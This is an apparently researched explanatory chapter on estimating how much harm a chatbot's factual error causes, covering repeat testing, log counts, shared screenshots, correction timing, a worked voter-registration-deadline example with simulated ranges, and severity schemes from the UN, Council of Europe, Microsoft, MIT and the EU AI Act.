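One correct answer doesn't show that a model will keep answering correctly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent.

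If a model gives the wrong answer a fraction *w* of the time, the chance of seeing only correct answers in *m* attempts is (1 − *w*)^*m*. For an error that appears in 5% of answers, 20 attempts will miss it 36% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes 59 attempts. The attempts should use the same wording and product as the reporter did, because a model accessed through an API may lack the web search or instructions that the public version has. They should also start quickly, since a news article about the mistake may change what the chatbot finds when it searches.

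To count instances in the logs, the assessor searches for several wordings of the error and reads a sample of the results. Suppose a search for the wrong parking-permit date returns 1,500 conversations, and 160 of a random 200 contain the error, which suggests about 1,200 instances. The search will miss some, so the assessor also reads 500 of the 10,000 other conversations about permits. If 40 of those contain the error in different words, there are about 800 more instances, which brings *n* to about 2,000.

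### Finding the copies

The same problem arises with public posts, because a keyword search misses those that word the error differently. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) searched Bluesky for 340 claims that had received helpful Community Notes on X in late May 2026. They found 140 of the claims, in 916 posts. A keyword search found 550 of these posts, and a search that compares meanings found 763.

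The overlap between two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many posts both missed. The keyword search found 397 of the 763 posts that the other search found, or 52%. If its 550 posts were also 52% of all matching posts, there were about 1,057 in total, and both searches missed about 140. The number missed is probably higher, because posts that are easy to find with one method tend to be easy to find with the other, and because the researchers kept only the top 20 results from each search for each claim.

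Nearly half of the matching posts (47.8%) appeared after a helpful note existed on X. People on Bluesky don't see X's notes, so a correction on one platform does little to stop new copies on another. Arora and colleagues left out claims that depended on an image or video, so the figures don't cover most screenshots. Finding those also requires searching for matching images.

### Predicting growth from the first few reshares

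An assessor who has found 50 copies can't follow up on all of them, and most will stop spreading on their own. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) tested whether the early spread of a cascade can be used to predict if it will keep growing.

"Can Cascades be Predicted?" examined whether a Facebook photo that had been reshared *k* times would reach 2*k* reshares. Cascade sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent α close to 2. The median size of all cascades that reach at least *k* is *k* × 2^(1 ÷ (α − 1)), which is about 2*k* when α is close to 2. About half of the photos that reach any given size therefore double it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

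The data covered 150,572 public photos that people and organisations uploaded in June 2013. Each had at least five reshares, and the researchers followed them for 28 days. With all the information available after the first five reshares, a model correctly predicted 79.5% of the time whether a photo would reach ten reshares. The table shows how well the model did with only some of that information.

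| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of views and reshares | 78.0% |
| Who reshared the photo | 73.0% |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| Shape of the cascade | 67.1% |
| Who posted it | 63.7% |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |

Predictions of spread based on content were barely better than guessing, and content is most of what an assessor knows before anyone posts an error. Early reshares also show that the post has reached people willing to pass it on, and how quickly they do so. By then, some of the chance events that make forecasts before posting so poor have also happened.

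The task was also easier, because predicting whether a cascade will double is simpler than predicting its final size, and Cheng and colleagues left out photos with fewer than five reshares. So their 79.5% accuracy isn't comparable with the R² of 48% that Martin and colleagues achieved on Twitter with predictions made before posting. Accuracy was above 80% for photos from pages (the accounts of brands and public figures) but just under 70% for photos from individual users, who probably post most screenshots of chatbots.

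The doubling rule is useful even without a model. Out of 1,000 copies that reach five reshares, about 500 should reach 10, 250 should reach 20 and eight should reach 640. Checking each copy's count every hour would show which ones are speeding up. In the Facebook data, the best single predictor was the pace of the more recent reshares, which had an accuracy of 73% on its own. On feeds that recommend posts from strangers, the pace of new views may be a better signal than the pace of reshares, but the Facebook study can't confirm that.

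### How much a correction can still prevent

The value of *c*, the fraction of exposures that correction doesn't prevent, depends heavily on timing. If the number of new exposures per hour halves every *h* hours, the share still to come *t* hours after posting is 2^(−*t*/*h*). A correction that prevents a fraction *p* of those remaining exposures gives:

c = 1 − p × 2^(−t/h)

If exposures have a half-life of six hours, half are still to come after six hours and a quarter after 12. About 9% remain after 21 hours, the median wait for a helpful note in *Asking Grok*, so even deleting the post (*p* = 1) at that point would prevent no more than about 9% of the total. The *c* of 0.75 in the parking-permit example would require deleting every copy 12 hours after it appeared.

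Six hours is close to one measured value, but half-lives vary enormously.

| What researchers counted | Half-life | Share left after 21 hours, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Views of ordinary tweets, January 2023 | 80 minutes (median) | 0.002% |
| Reposts of X posts with displayed notes, 2022–2024 | 6.25 hours (mean) | 10% |
| Views of YouTube news videos | 4 to 15 hours (country averages) | 3% to 38% |
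| Comments on TikTok food videos without fear messages | 1.03 days (median) | 56% |
| Comments on TikTok videos that spread fear about food | 1.82 days (median) | 72% |

The tweet figure comes from *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023), which tracked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets. Most tweets get very few views, so the figure is the half-life of a post that hardly anyone sees. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) measured the reposts. The YouTube averages are from *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025), and the TikTok medians are from *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (Shin and Chaudhary, 2026).

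Part of the gap between platforms comes from how long the researchers watched. The tweet and YouTube half-lives are the time to reach half of the first day's views, and the X figure is the time to reach half of the first 36 hours' reposts, while Shin and Chaudhary counted comments for up to a year. Comments may also continue after views decline, because people may go on arguing under a video that few new viewers are seeing. Still, a correction made after a day can probably prevent more of an error's spread on TikTok than on X. The fear videos got 62% fewer views than the others but more shares per view, so an error can reach a small audience and still keep spreading for a long time.

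One reason for the fast decay on X is that its main ranking system drops any post older than 48 hours before scoring posts for a feed, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). People can still reach an old post through a link or a search, and somebody can upload the screenshot again as a new post.

### The long tail of views

A single half-life poorly describes the posts that matter most. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, recorded the views and reposts of 40,078 posts on X every five minutes between March and June 2023. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a group of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted so that the group's combined history matched the post's own until its note appeared.

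They report each note's effect on later reposts and on the post's total reposts. Dividing the effect on the total by the effect on later reposts gives the share of reposts still to come when the note appeared. For notes that appeared within 12 hours, that share is 24.9 ÷ 49.6, or 50%.

| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts | Share of reposts still to come | Share by the formula (h = 6) |
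|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% | 47% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% | 13% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% | 2% |

The last column uses the middle of each time range. The formula works well for the first few hours, but its later estimates of remaining attention are far too low because attention fades more slowly as a post ages. Views last even longer than reposts. The same division for views, 5.5 ÷ 13.5, gives about 41% still to come when the note appeared, even though the median note took about 23 hours to appear. With a six-hour half-life, only 7% would have remained by then.

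These are averages across posts that would have had 2.89 million views each without a note. The biggest posts dominate the averages, but they also account for most exposures. A company that can record views every hour should use its own curve instead of the formula. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), which covers illegal content on five platforms, likewise found that removal within a day does the most good, but that removal becomes futile only after 46 days.

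### What Community Notes achieve

*c* should be measured by views, not reposts. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46.1% relative to the comparison, but views fell by only 13.5%. Readers were much less willing to share the post, while X kept showing it. Over a post's whole life, the note prevented 11.6% of reposts and 5.5% of views, so *c* was about 0.945.

Chuai and colleagues studied 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024, comparing posts that displayed notes with similar posts that did not. They found a larger drop in reposts after a note appeared (62.0%), but the drop in total reposts was again small (15.3%). They estimate that notes appearing two hours after posting would have prevented 53.1% of all reposts, but the median time for notes to appear was 18.1 hours.

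Notes also lead some people to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the threshold for display, and found that a displayed note roughly doubled the odds of deletion. Deleting a post removes one copy but may not change the user's habits, since *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no measurable effect on what corrected users posted later.

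A late note can slightly increase a post's views. When a note appeared more than 47 hours after the post, later views were 13.6% higher than the comparison, perhaps because the note drew attention to something people had stopped looking at. An AI company that publicly quotes a forgotten screenshot to deny it also risks drawing attention to it.

Since those measurements, X has added a way to show a note about an image on other posts that contain the same image, which should help with screenshots. AI systems now write notes too. The one described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) was the first to propose a note on 60% of the posts studied, not counting notes it later deleted. This should shorten the wait, although people still rate each note before X displays it.

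Coverage is still the bigger limit. Wack and Warren's final sample consisted of posts that users had asked Grok to verify, and only 3.3% of them had a displayed note. So *c* is very close to 1 for a typical copy, as it is for a public reply.

### What people believe after a correction

Seeing a false post with a correction under it still counts as an exposure, but probably a less harmful one. To measure how much false belief remains after a correction, an experiment needs three groups: one that sees nothing, one that sees the error, and one that sees the error with its correction. Suppose 10% of the first group believe the wrong renewal date, compared with 60% of the second and 20% of the third. The error added 50 percentage points and 10 of them remain after the correction, so a fifth of the false belief caused by the error persists.

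False claims can keep influencing people after they are corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Wack and Warren cite meta-analyses and experiments in several countries which found that corrections reduce belief in false claims. But no single estimate of how much belief remains would suit every error. Readers can replace a wrong date with the correct one, but they may still suspect a company of fraud after reading a denial. Slaughter and colleagues warn that seeing a false claim can make people more likely to agree with it later, even if they doubted it at first.

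If a fraction *k* of the false belief remains among people who see the correction, and *S* is the share of exposures still to come, then:

c = 1 − S × (1 − (1 − p) × k)

Strictly, a weaker belief lowers *e*, the harm per exposure, but including that effect in *c* and leaving *e* unchanged is simpler. With the X figures for views (*S* = 0.41 and *p* = 0.135) and an invented *k* of 0.5, *c* falls from 0.945 to 0.77, assuming that everyone who sees the post also reads the note. Most of a note's benefit may come from changing what viewers believe, which would not show up in a study that counts only views or reposts.

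Correcting only some copies can do harm. In one experiment that Wack and Warren cite, labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. If a platform labels three copies of a screenshot and misses the fourth, people may trust the fourth a little more.

### Correcting the model

Fixing the model leaves existing copies of the error online, as with Grok's ballot deadlines, and removing every copy doesn't stop the model from repeating the error to the next person who asks. A test that Full Fact published on 28 August 2026 suggests that publishing a fact-check doesn't reliably solve both problems, even though many chatbots search the web before they answer.

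The charity asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after it wrote about them. It recorded 39 major errors over five months. On the four claims in the table, at least one model repeated its mistake after the fact-check appeared.

| False claim | Models that got it wrong before | Models that still got it wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission is real | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
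| Video of a September 2025 march shows one in May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| A fake picture of a human chain in Iran is real | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
| An AI-generated video of a protest is real | Grok | Grok |

Five of these 12 mistakes remained. That isn't a general rate of persistence, because the table includes only claims on which some model stayed wrong. The fact-checks may not have caused the other seven to disappear, since chatbots change their answers from day to day. A fair test would need a comparison with similar false claims that nobody had fact-checked. Many of the claims also concerned images and videos, where a model has to connect the picture to the fact-check before it can use it.

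Full Fact also found that Grok made a new mistake about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Before Full Fact's article, Grok had attributed a false quotation to him, and afterwards it said he wasn't the mayor. After any fix, it is therefore worth repeating the original question dozens of times and then asking related ones. For the ballot deadlines, that would have meant asking about other states and candidates, and trying other wordings.

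### Deciding what to do next

The company can also write to the people who asked, which is often the most useful correction. Its logs may show which account received each wrong answer, though it usually can't identify people who only saw a screenshot. A message sent before the permits expire could prevent most of the harm to direct users.

Suppose the parking-permit chatbot has given 1,000 wrong answers so far and gives 100 more each day. Searches turn up ten copies with 4,000 views in total. Past posts suggest that 40% of the copies' eventual views are still to come, which would be about 2,670 more views.

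| Action today | Most harm it could prevent |
|---|---|
| Write to the 1,000 people who asked | £1,500 |
| Remove all ten copies | £400 |
| Fix the model | £195 for each day the error would have continued |

These figures use the original estimates of £1.50 for each direct user, 15 pence for each further exposure and £1.95 for each new wrong answer. The messages rank first, and the fix overtakes removing the copies after a little over two days. For the 2024 ballot deadlines, removing copies would probably have ranked much higher, because strangers had almost as much at stake as the subscribers who asked.

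The revised estimate should separate the harm already done from the harm still to come, since only the harm still to come can justify further work. The team replaces the guessed *n* with the count from the logs and the guessed audience with recorded views, and may change the error's severity rating. Each version needs a date and a list of the platforms the team searched. Otherwise a later reader could mistake a wider search for a growing audience, or take a total of 4,000 views as the whole audience when nobody had searched TikTok.

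## A worked estimate for one error in four products

Every US state except North Dakota requires people to register before they vote, and in most states the deadline falls days or weeks before the election. If a chatbot gives a deadline that is too late, someone who relies on it may be unable to vote. The harm is also easy to count, since each case is one person who misses the deadline because of the wrong answer.

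Missing a registration deadline doesn't always prevent someone from voting, because some states let people register and vote in person on the same visit (Good Morning America, 2024). In states without that option, it probably does in most cases. Street, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Voter Registration Deadline Effects with Web Search Data*, estimated that at least 80% of the additional people who would have registered in 2012 under a later deadline would also have voted.

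### How often chatbots get voting rules wrong

McQue's NPR report on chatbots and the 2026 midterm elections drew on a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the test, gives the main figures in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an inaccurate or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web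 version.

Two other tests found different rates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers two rounds of questions to ChatGPT and Google's search summaries. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a June 2026 test of six models on ordinary voters' questions in English and Spanish.

| Test | When | Answers with a wrong or outdated fact |
|---|---|---|
| States United, six states | September–October 2025 | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
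| States United, three states | January–February 2026 | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, ten states | June 2026 | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | 13.9% |

The tests asked different questions, so these rates don't show that chatbots got worse during 2026. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, where old information is most likely to be wrong. Another 16% of the English answers in their test were correct but incomplete. Some left out a deadline, which can also make a voter miss it.

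These averages don't measure *w*, the fraction of answers containing the error, for one particular deadline. De la Fuente and colleagues asked how Arizona voters can fix a ballot signature that officials can't verify. Seven of the 12 answers were wrong or outdated, and every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. A chatbot would have to answer about 144,000 questions to give 20,000 wrong answers at the 13.9% rate, but only about 34,000 at a rate of seven in 12.

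### Four products, one wrong deadline

Suppose four products all give the same wrong registration deadline for one state. All four estimates use a *c* of 0.9, meaning that correction prevents a tenth of further exposures, and an *e* of 0.0005, or one missed deadline per 2,000 uncorrected exposures. These values and the inputs in the table are illustrative.

| Product | n | d | s | A | Direct cases | Further cases | Total |
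|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private chat | 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 400 | 45 | 445 |
| Public reply bot | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 450 | 470 |
| Search summary | 400,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 90 | 4,090 |
| Election office assistant | 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 300 | 7 | 307 |

In the private chat, 20,000 wrong answers cause 400 direct cases, at 0.02 cases per answer. Users share 20 of the answers, which together get 100,000 further exposures. Correction reduces these to 90,000, which add 45 cases at one case per 2,000 exposures.

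The value of *e* is low because most people who see a shared answer don't need the deadline. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025), 73.6% of citizens of voting age were registered in 2024, which leaves about a quarter who weren't. If the state has 4% of the country's citizens and people see the post equally often everywhere, about 1% of viewers are unregistered citizens of that state. If half of those believe the date and a tenth of the believers miss the deadline because of it, *e* is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.0005. (Some registered voters have moved and must register again, so 1% may be a little low.)

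In the table, *d* is lower for searchers than for chatbot users, on the assumption that more searchers are already registered or will click through to an official page. It is highest for the election office's users, because someone who asks the office itself has little reason to check the answer elsewhere.

The search summary causes the most harm in this example because it repeats the error so often. Each wrong summary does half as much direct harm as a wrong answer in the private chat, and users share it a tenth as often, but there are 20 times as many wrong summaries. For the public bot, spread accounts for 450 of the 470 cases.

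An error can do more harm in a small audience than in a much larger one when everyone in the small audience needs the information. The 3,000 users of the election office's assistant account for 300 missed deadlines, while the 200,000 people who see a screenshot of the search summary account for 90 (if each sees it once). For the same reason, a post seen by 400,000 people who all live in the affected state would do about as much harm as one seen by 10 million people across the country.

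The search summary's lead depends on *n*, and it stays first as long as it gives the wrong date more than about 46,000 times. We can't tell whether it does from surveys of who uses each product. States United cites Pew figures showing that 60% of US adults read AI summaries in search results and 44% use ChatGPT, which is far less than a 20-fold difference. Finding out how often people ask each product about this deadline would require the companies' logs.

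A search company can also change *n* suddenly. In February 2026, during States United's second round of tests, Google began replacing the written summaries for many election searches with a list of links. A search that shows the list instead of a summary produces no new instances of the error. The summaries came back on some later dates, so an assessor who checked on only one day could have concluded either that the risk was gone or that nothing had changed.

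### One post seen by 10 million people

Suppose that someone with a very large following posts a screenshot of one of these answers, and 10 million people see it once each. With the same values of *c* and *e*, the post would cause 10,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.0005, or 4,500, missed deadlines. That is more than the search summary's 4,090, so whichever product the screenshot came from would rank first. Even the election office's assistant would rise from last to first, with about 4,800 cases.

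Adding 4,500 cases is correct only once the post exists. Before release, a true mean for *A* already includes the small chance of such a post. In the private-chat estimate, a 1% chance of one post with 10 million views would account for all 100,000 expected further exposures. The 45 further cases could then be an average over 100 elections, where sharing causes 4,500 missed deadlines in one and almost no harm in the rest.

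A manager who sees only the total of 445 can't tell whether the company faces a steady problem or a rare disaster. Both require a better answer, but a rare disaster also requires someone on duty who can reach the platforms quickly.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

An assessor can make this difference visible by giving each input a range and simulating the result:

1. For each uncertain input, choose a low and a high value with a 90% chance of containing the true one.
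2. Draw a random value for every input, using a heavy-tailed distribution for *A*.
3. Calculate *H*, the total harm, and record it.
4. Repeat 100,000 times and sort the results.

The median is the middle result, and the 99th percentile is the result that 99% of runs stay below. The range for *A* should cover both uncertainty about its long-run average and luck in a particular election. Street and colleagues make the same distinction by using prediction intervals, which are wider than confidence intervals because they also cover the variation in outcomes that would remain even if the model's values were exactly right.

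If harm is the product of independent lognormal inputs, it is also lognormal, so its percentiles can be calculated exactly and used to check the simulation. For the public bot's further cases, suppose *n*, *A* and *e* are independent lognormals with the means in the example and illustrative sigmas of 0.4, 1.5 and 0.8. The sigma of their product is √(0.4² + 1.5² + 0.8²), or about 1.75. For the search summary's direct cases, *n* and *d* have illustrative sigmas of 0.4 and 0.8, which combine to about 0.89.

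| Cases | Median | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bot, further cases | 98 | 450 | 5,700 |
| Search summary, direct cases | 2,700 | 4,000 | 21,500 |

At the median, the search summary does 27 times as much harm as the public bot, but at the 99th percentile it does less than four times as much. The public bot's result falls below its mean in about four runs out of five. It is better to report the median, the mean and the 99th percentile, because the median alone would make the bot look almost harmless and the mean alone would overstate the harm in most elections.

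The simulation needs many runs because a few enormous results contribute so much to the mean. For the public bot, the mean of 1,000 runs would typically be off by about 14%, compared with 1.4% for 100,000 runs. When only a few people share the answer, as with the private chat's 20 copies, each run should draw a separate audience for every copy. Drawing one audience and multiplying it by 20 would give every copy the same audience size and exaggerate the extremes.

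The inputs may also be correlated. People ask about a deadline most often just before it, which is probably also when they are most likely to share an answer. If the logarithms of *n* and *A* have a correlation of 0.5, the public bot's mean rises from 450 further cases to about 610. A simulation that draws the two independently would leave out this increase.

Ranges don't cover the possibility that the whole approach is wrong. Street and colleagues used searches for phrases such as "register to vote" after each state's deadline to estimate how many more Americans would have registered in 2012 if every state had kept registration open until Election Day. Their four main models gave totals between 3.49 and 3.89 million, and other versions went up to 4.5 million. To test their method, they also predicted registrations before the deadline in each of 16 states, using a model built without that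 state's data. The true figure fell within the 90% interval in 14 of them. A company could test its own method in the same way, by predicting the audiences of past errors and comparing its predictions with the recorded views.

### Which input to check first

The simplest test is to vary one input at a time from the low end of its range to the high end, holding the others fixed. The next table does this for the public bot, whose total is 470. The ranges for *n*, *A* and *e* follow from the sigmas above, and those for *d* and *c* are also illustrative.

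| Input | Low value | High value | Total at low value | Total at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean audience per reply (A) | 28 | 3,830 | 33 | 1,744 |
| Harm per further exposure (e) | 0.0001 | 0.00135 | 110 | 1,235 |
| Instances (n) | 480 | 1,780 | 226 | 837 |
| Fraction left after correction (c) | 0.75 | 1 | 395 | 520 |
| Harm to a direct user (d) | 0.005 | 0.05 | 455 | 500 |

*A* matters most for the public bot, where it accounts for 74% of the variance in the logarithm of the number of further cases, compared with 21% for *e* and 5% for *n*. It is also the easiest of the three to measure once the bot has replied, because the platform records impressions. If those records confirmed the average of 1,000, the 99th percentile would fall from 5,700 further cases to about 2,400, and most of the remaining uncertainty would come from *e*.

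For the search summary, even a tenfold increase in *A* would add only 810 cases to the total of 4,090. Most of the uncertainty in that total comes from *d*, so the company would learn more from an experiment that shows unregistered people either the right date or the wrong one than from tracking screenshots of the summary.

### Counting too many people

The public bot's million further exposures may come from far fewer than a million people. If the average viewer sees the wrong date four times and only the first view matters, the estimate falls from 450 further cases to about 113. An assessor who uses reach instead of exposures must also use a value of *e* that measures harm per person.

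Audiences on different platforms overlap too. Suppose 600,000 people see a screenshot on X, 500,000 see it on Instagram and 200,000 of them see it on both. The reach is 600,000 + 500,000 − 200,000, or 900,000. Without a figure for the overlap, the assessor knows only that the reach is between 600,000 (if everyone who saw it on Instagram also saw it on X) and 1.1 million (if nobody saw both). A survey of where people saw the screenshot could narrow that range.

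The four products' totals add up to 5,312 cases, but that is too high if some people used more than one product. Someone who sees the wrong date in a search summary and then gets it from a chatbot can miss the deadline only once. The second answer may make them more certain of the date, so the combined risk may be higher than from either answer alone. It is safer to group people by which products they used and estimate the risk for each group.

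The person who asked is also easy to count twice, because a public reply's impressions include the times that person viewed it, and *d* already covers the harm to them. Subtracting one view barely changes an average of 1,000, but it matters for a bot whose typical reply gets only a few views.

### What would have happened anyway

Many people miss registration deadlines for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots. The Street and colleagues estimate for 2012 comes to about 3.5 million people nationwide who wanted to register but were too late. If they were spread evenly, a state with 4% of the country's citizens would have had roughly 140,000 of them. The private chat's 445 cases would be too few to notice in that state's records, and even the 4,500 from the post with 10 million views would be about 3% of the 140,000.

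An assessor therefore needs a comparison group. If 3% of the private chat's users miss the deadline after getting the wrong date, and 1% of similar users miss it after getting the right one, *d* is 0.02 instead of 0.03.

The comparison also depends on when people ask. Street and colleagues found that, in states without same-day registration, more people registered on deadline day than on any other day. An answer that gives the deadline as one day too late could therefore cause many people who planned to register at the last minute to miss it. Someone who gets the same wrong answer two months earlier has more time to hear the right date from a friend, a campaign or the election office.

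What would have happened otherwise also depends on what the company plans to do. If it corrects the date, its users get the right answer, which prevents all 400 direct cases. If it makes the chatbot refuse to answer, many users will ask another one. If they all do, and seven in 12 get the same wrong date there (the error rate in the Arizona signature example), refusing would prevent only 167 of the 400 cases. An assessor who assumed that everyone would find the right date elsewhere would greatly overestimate the benefit of refusing.

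### When the most shared errors are the least believed

Multiplying the average audience by the average harm per exposure works only if popular posts are about as believable as unpopular ones.

Suppose the public bot gives the wrong deadline in 1,000 replies. In 100 of them it also names Abraham Lincoln as the state's current governor, and people repost those as a joke. The other 900 look normal.

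| Replies | Number | Average views | Harm per exposure (e) | Further cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridiculous | 100 | 9,100 | 0.00005 | 41 |
| Normal | 900 | 100 | 0.00055 | 45 |
| All, calculated separately | 1,000 | | | 86 |
| All, from the two averages | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 450 |

The original estimate used the correct averages, a mean audience of 1,000 and a mean *e* of 0.0005 across the replies. But multiplying them gives more than five times the real harm, because 91% of the views went to replies that hardly anyone believed. In general, the mean of *A* × *e* equals the product of the two means plus their covariance, which is negative here.

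The estimate from the averages can also be too low. Suppose the 100 popular replies instead claim that officials quietly moved the deadline, which makes people both angrier and more likely to believe the date. If *e* is 0.00275 for those replies and 0.00025 for the other 900, its average is still 0.0005, but the further cases rise to about 2,270, five times the estimate from the averages. The posts about ballot deadlines in 2024 may have been closer to this pattern, since they were alarming and many people had no reason to doubt them.

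A researcher can correct this by estimating each group separately or by weighting *e* by views, so that a post with 9,000 views counts 90 times as much as a post with 100. In the example with the ridiculous replies, the weighted *e* is 0.000095, which gives the correct total of 86. A survey of viewers gets this weighting if it chooses people at random from everyone who saw any of the replies. Choosing replies at random and testing how convincing each one is would give the misleading average of 0.0005.

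The post with 10 million views needs the same check. If it came from a comedian making fun of the answer, and viewers were a tenth as likely to believe the date, it would cause 450 cases instead of 4,500, and the search summary would usually stay in first place.

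## Counting the audience in a severity rating

A company that expects a wrong answer to cause 445 missed registration deadlines still has to decide how urgently to fix it. Most organisations sort problems into a few grades, such as low, high and critical, and a problem's grade determines who works on it and how soon. The company therefore has to decide how much the number of people affected should count towards the grade.

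### How existing schemes count people

Many schemes for rating harm to people build on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) divides severity into three parts. *Scale* is the gravity of the harm, *scope* is the number of people affected, and *irremediability* is any limit on restoring them to their position before the harm.

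Any one of the three can make a harm severe, so a grave harm to one person can qualify, as can a milder harm to very many people. Severity carries more weight than probability, which mainly helps a company decide which potential harms to deal with first.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, applies the same ideas to AI in a non-binding method called HUDERIA. In its *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), scope also covers how long the effects last and how vulnerable the affected people are. The method includes people affected in the future and covers effects that build up over time or in combination with other systems. Its definition of scope is broad enough to include people who see a shared answer. An earlier confidential draft was more explicit and listed systems that could "directly or indirectly"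 affect large populations as a risk factor.

HUDERIA lets assessors choose how to combine these factors, whether by formula, matrix or written rules, but suggests they consider both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many. For harm to democracy, it gives particular attention to wide and long-lasting effects. That would suit an error like the one about the 2024 ballot deadlines, where the likely harm was doubt about the election. Further guidance on the method's first stage followed in February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026).

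Harms modeling is Microsoft's method for teams designing a product. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* tells them to consider bystanders and other people who never use the product, as well as customers. A sample table from Microsoft covers ten types of harm, with separate columns for severity, scale, probability and frequency, followed by an overall potential for harm of low, moderate or high. It rates manipulation high and economic loss low. The ratings are qualitative judgements without a formula, so two teams could weight audience size very differently.

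MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates events that have already happened. A language model reads the reports of each case in the public AI Incident Database and rates the harm in 13 categories, each on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic.

| Scheme | Term for gravity | Term for the number affected | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Scale | Scope | Either can make a harm severe |
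| Council of Europe | Scale | Scope, which also covers duration and vulnerability | The assessor chooses a method |
| Microsoft's harms modeling | Severity | Scale | Qualitative judgement |
| MIT's tracker | Level of harm | No separate score | One level for each category |

"Scale" is the most confusing word in the table. The UN uses it to mean gravity. Microsoft's table has a separate column for severity, so it uses "scale" to mean how widely people feel the harm. Someone who moves from one scheme to the other without noticing the difference could enter a death as a small harm because it affected one person. HUDERIA also uses "level of exposure" to mean the proportion of a group that a system harms, not how often people see a post.

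MIT warns that its tracker doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. It can miss the harm from small factual errors for the same reason. The parking-permit chatbot does £3,900 of harm in total, but no driver loses more than £30, and hardly anyone would report a £30 loss as an AI incident. Rating an error type over a period is therefore better than rating each instance. The database also depends on voluntary reports, so it is probably more likely to include errors that spread in public than errors that stay in private chats.

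AI developers publish little about how they grade ordinary mistakes. Microsoft has detailed criteria for rating security flaws in its AI systems. It rates a flaw that lets an attacker take another user's data as critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important if the victim has to click on something. But it classifies problems with what the AI writes only as in or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". The categories for information and election integrity describe false content created to mislead people. A chatbot's accidental error about a voting deadline doesn't obviously fit either category, although Microsoft says its list isn't exhaustive.

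### Reach in European law

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models that pose a *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread at scale. When the European Commission decides whether a model belongs in this class, Annex XIII requires it to consider the number of registered end users, among other criteria. The Commission presumes a high market impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Neither count includes people who only see the model's output in a screenshot.

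The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code lists growth with a model's reach as one characteristic that can contribute to a systemic risk, but it doesn't require providers to count the audience of an ordinary wrong answer.

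Providers must also report serious incidents. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to someone's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. One death is enough, and the words "directly or indirectly" could cover someone who died after following an answer that a friend had shared. A joke that 10 million people see and nobody acts on would not qualify. The Code's deadlines also depend on the kind of harm, not the size of the audience. Signatories have 10 days to send a first report about a death and 15 days for serious harm to health.

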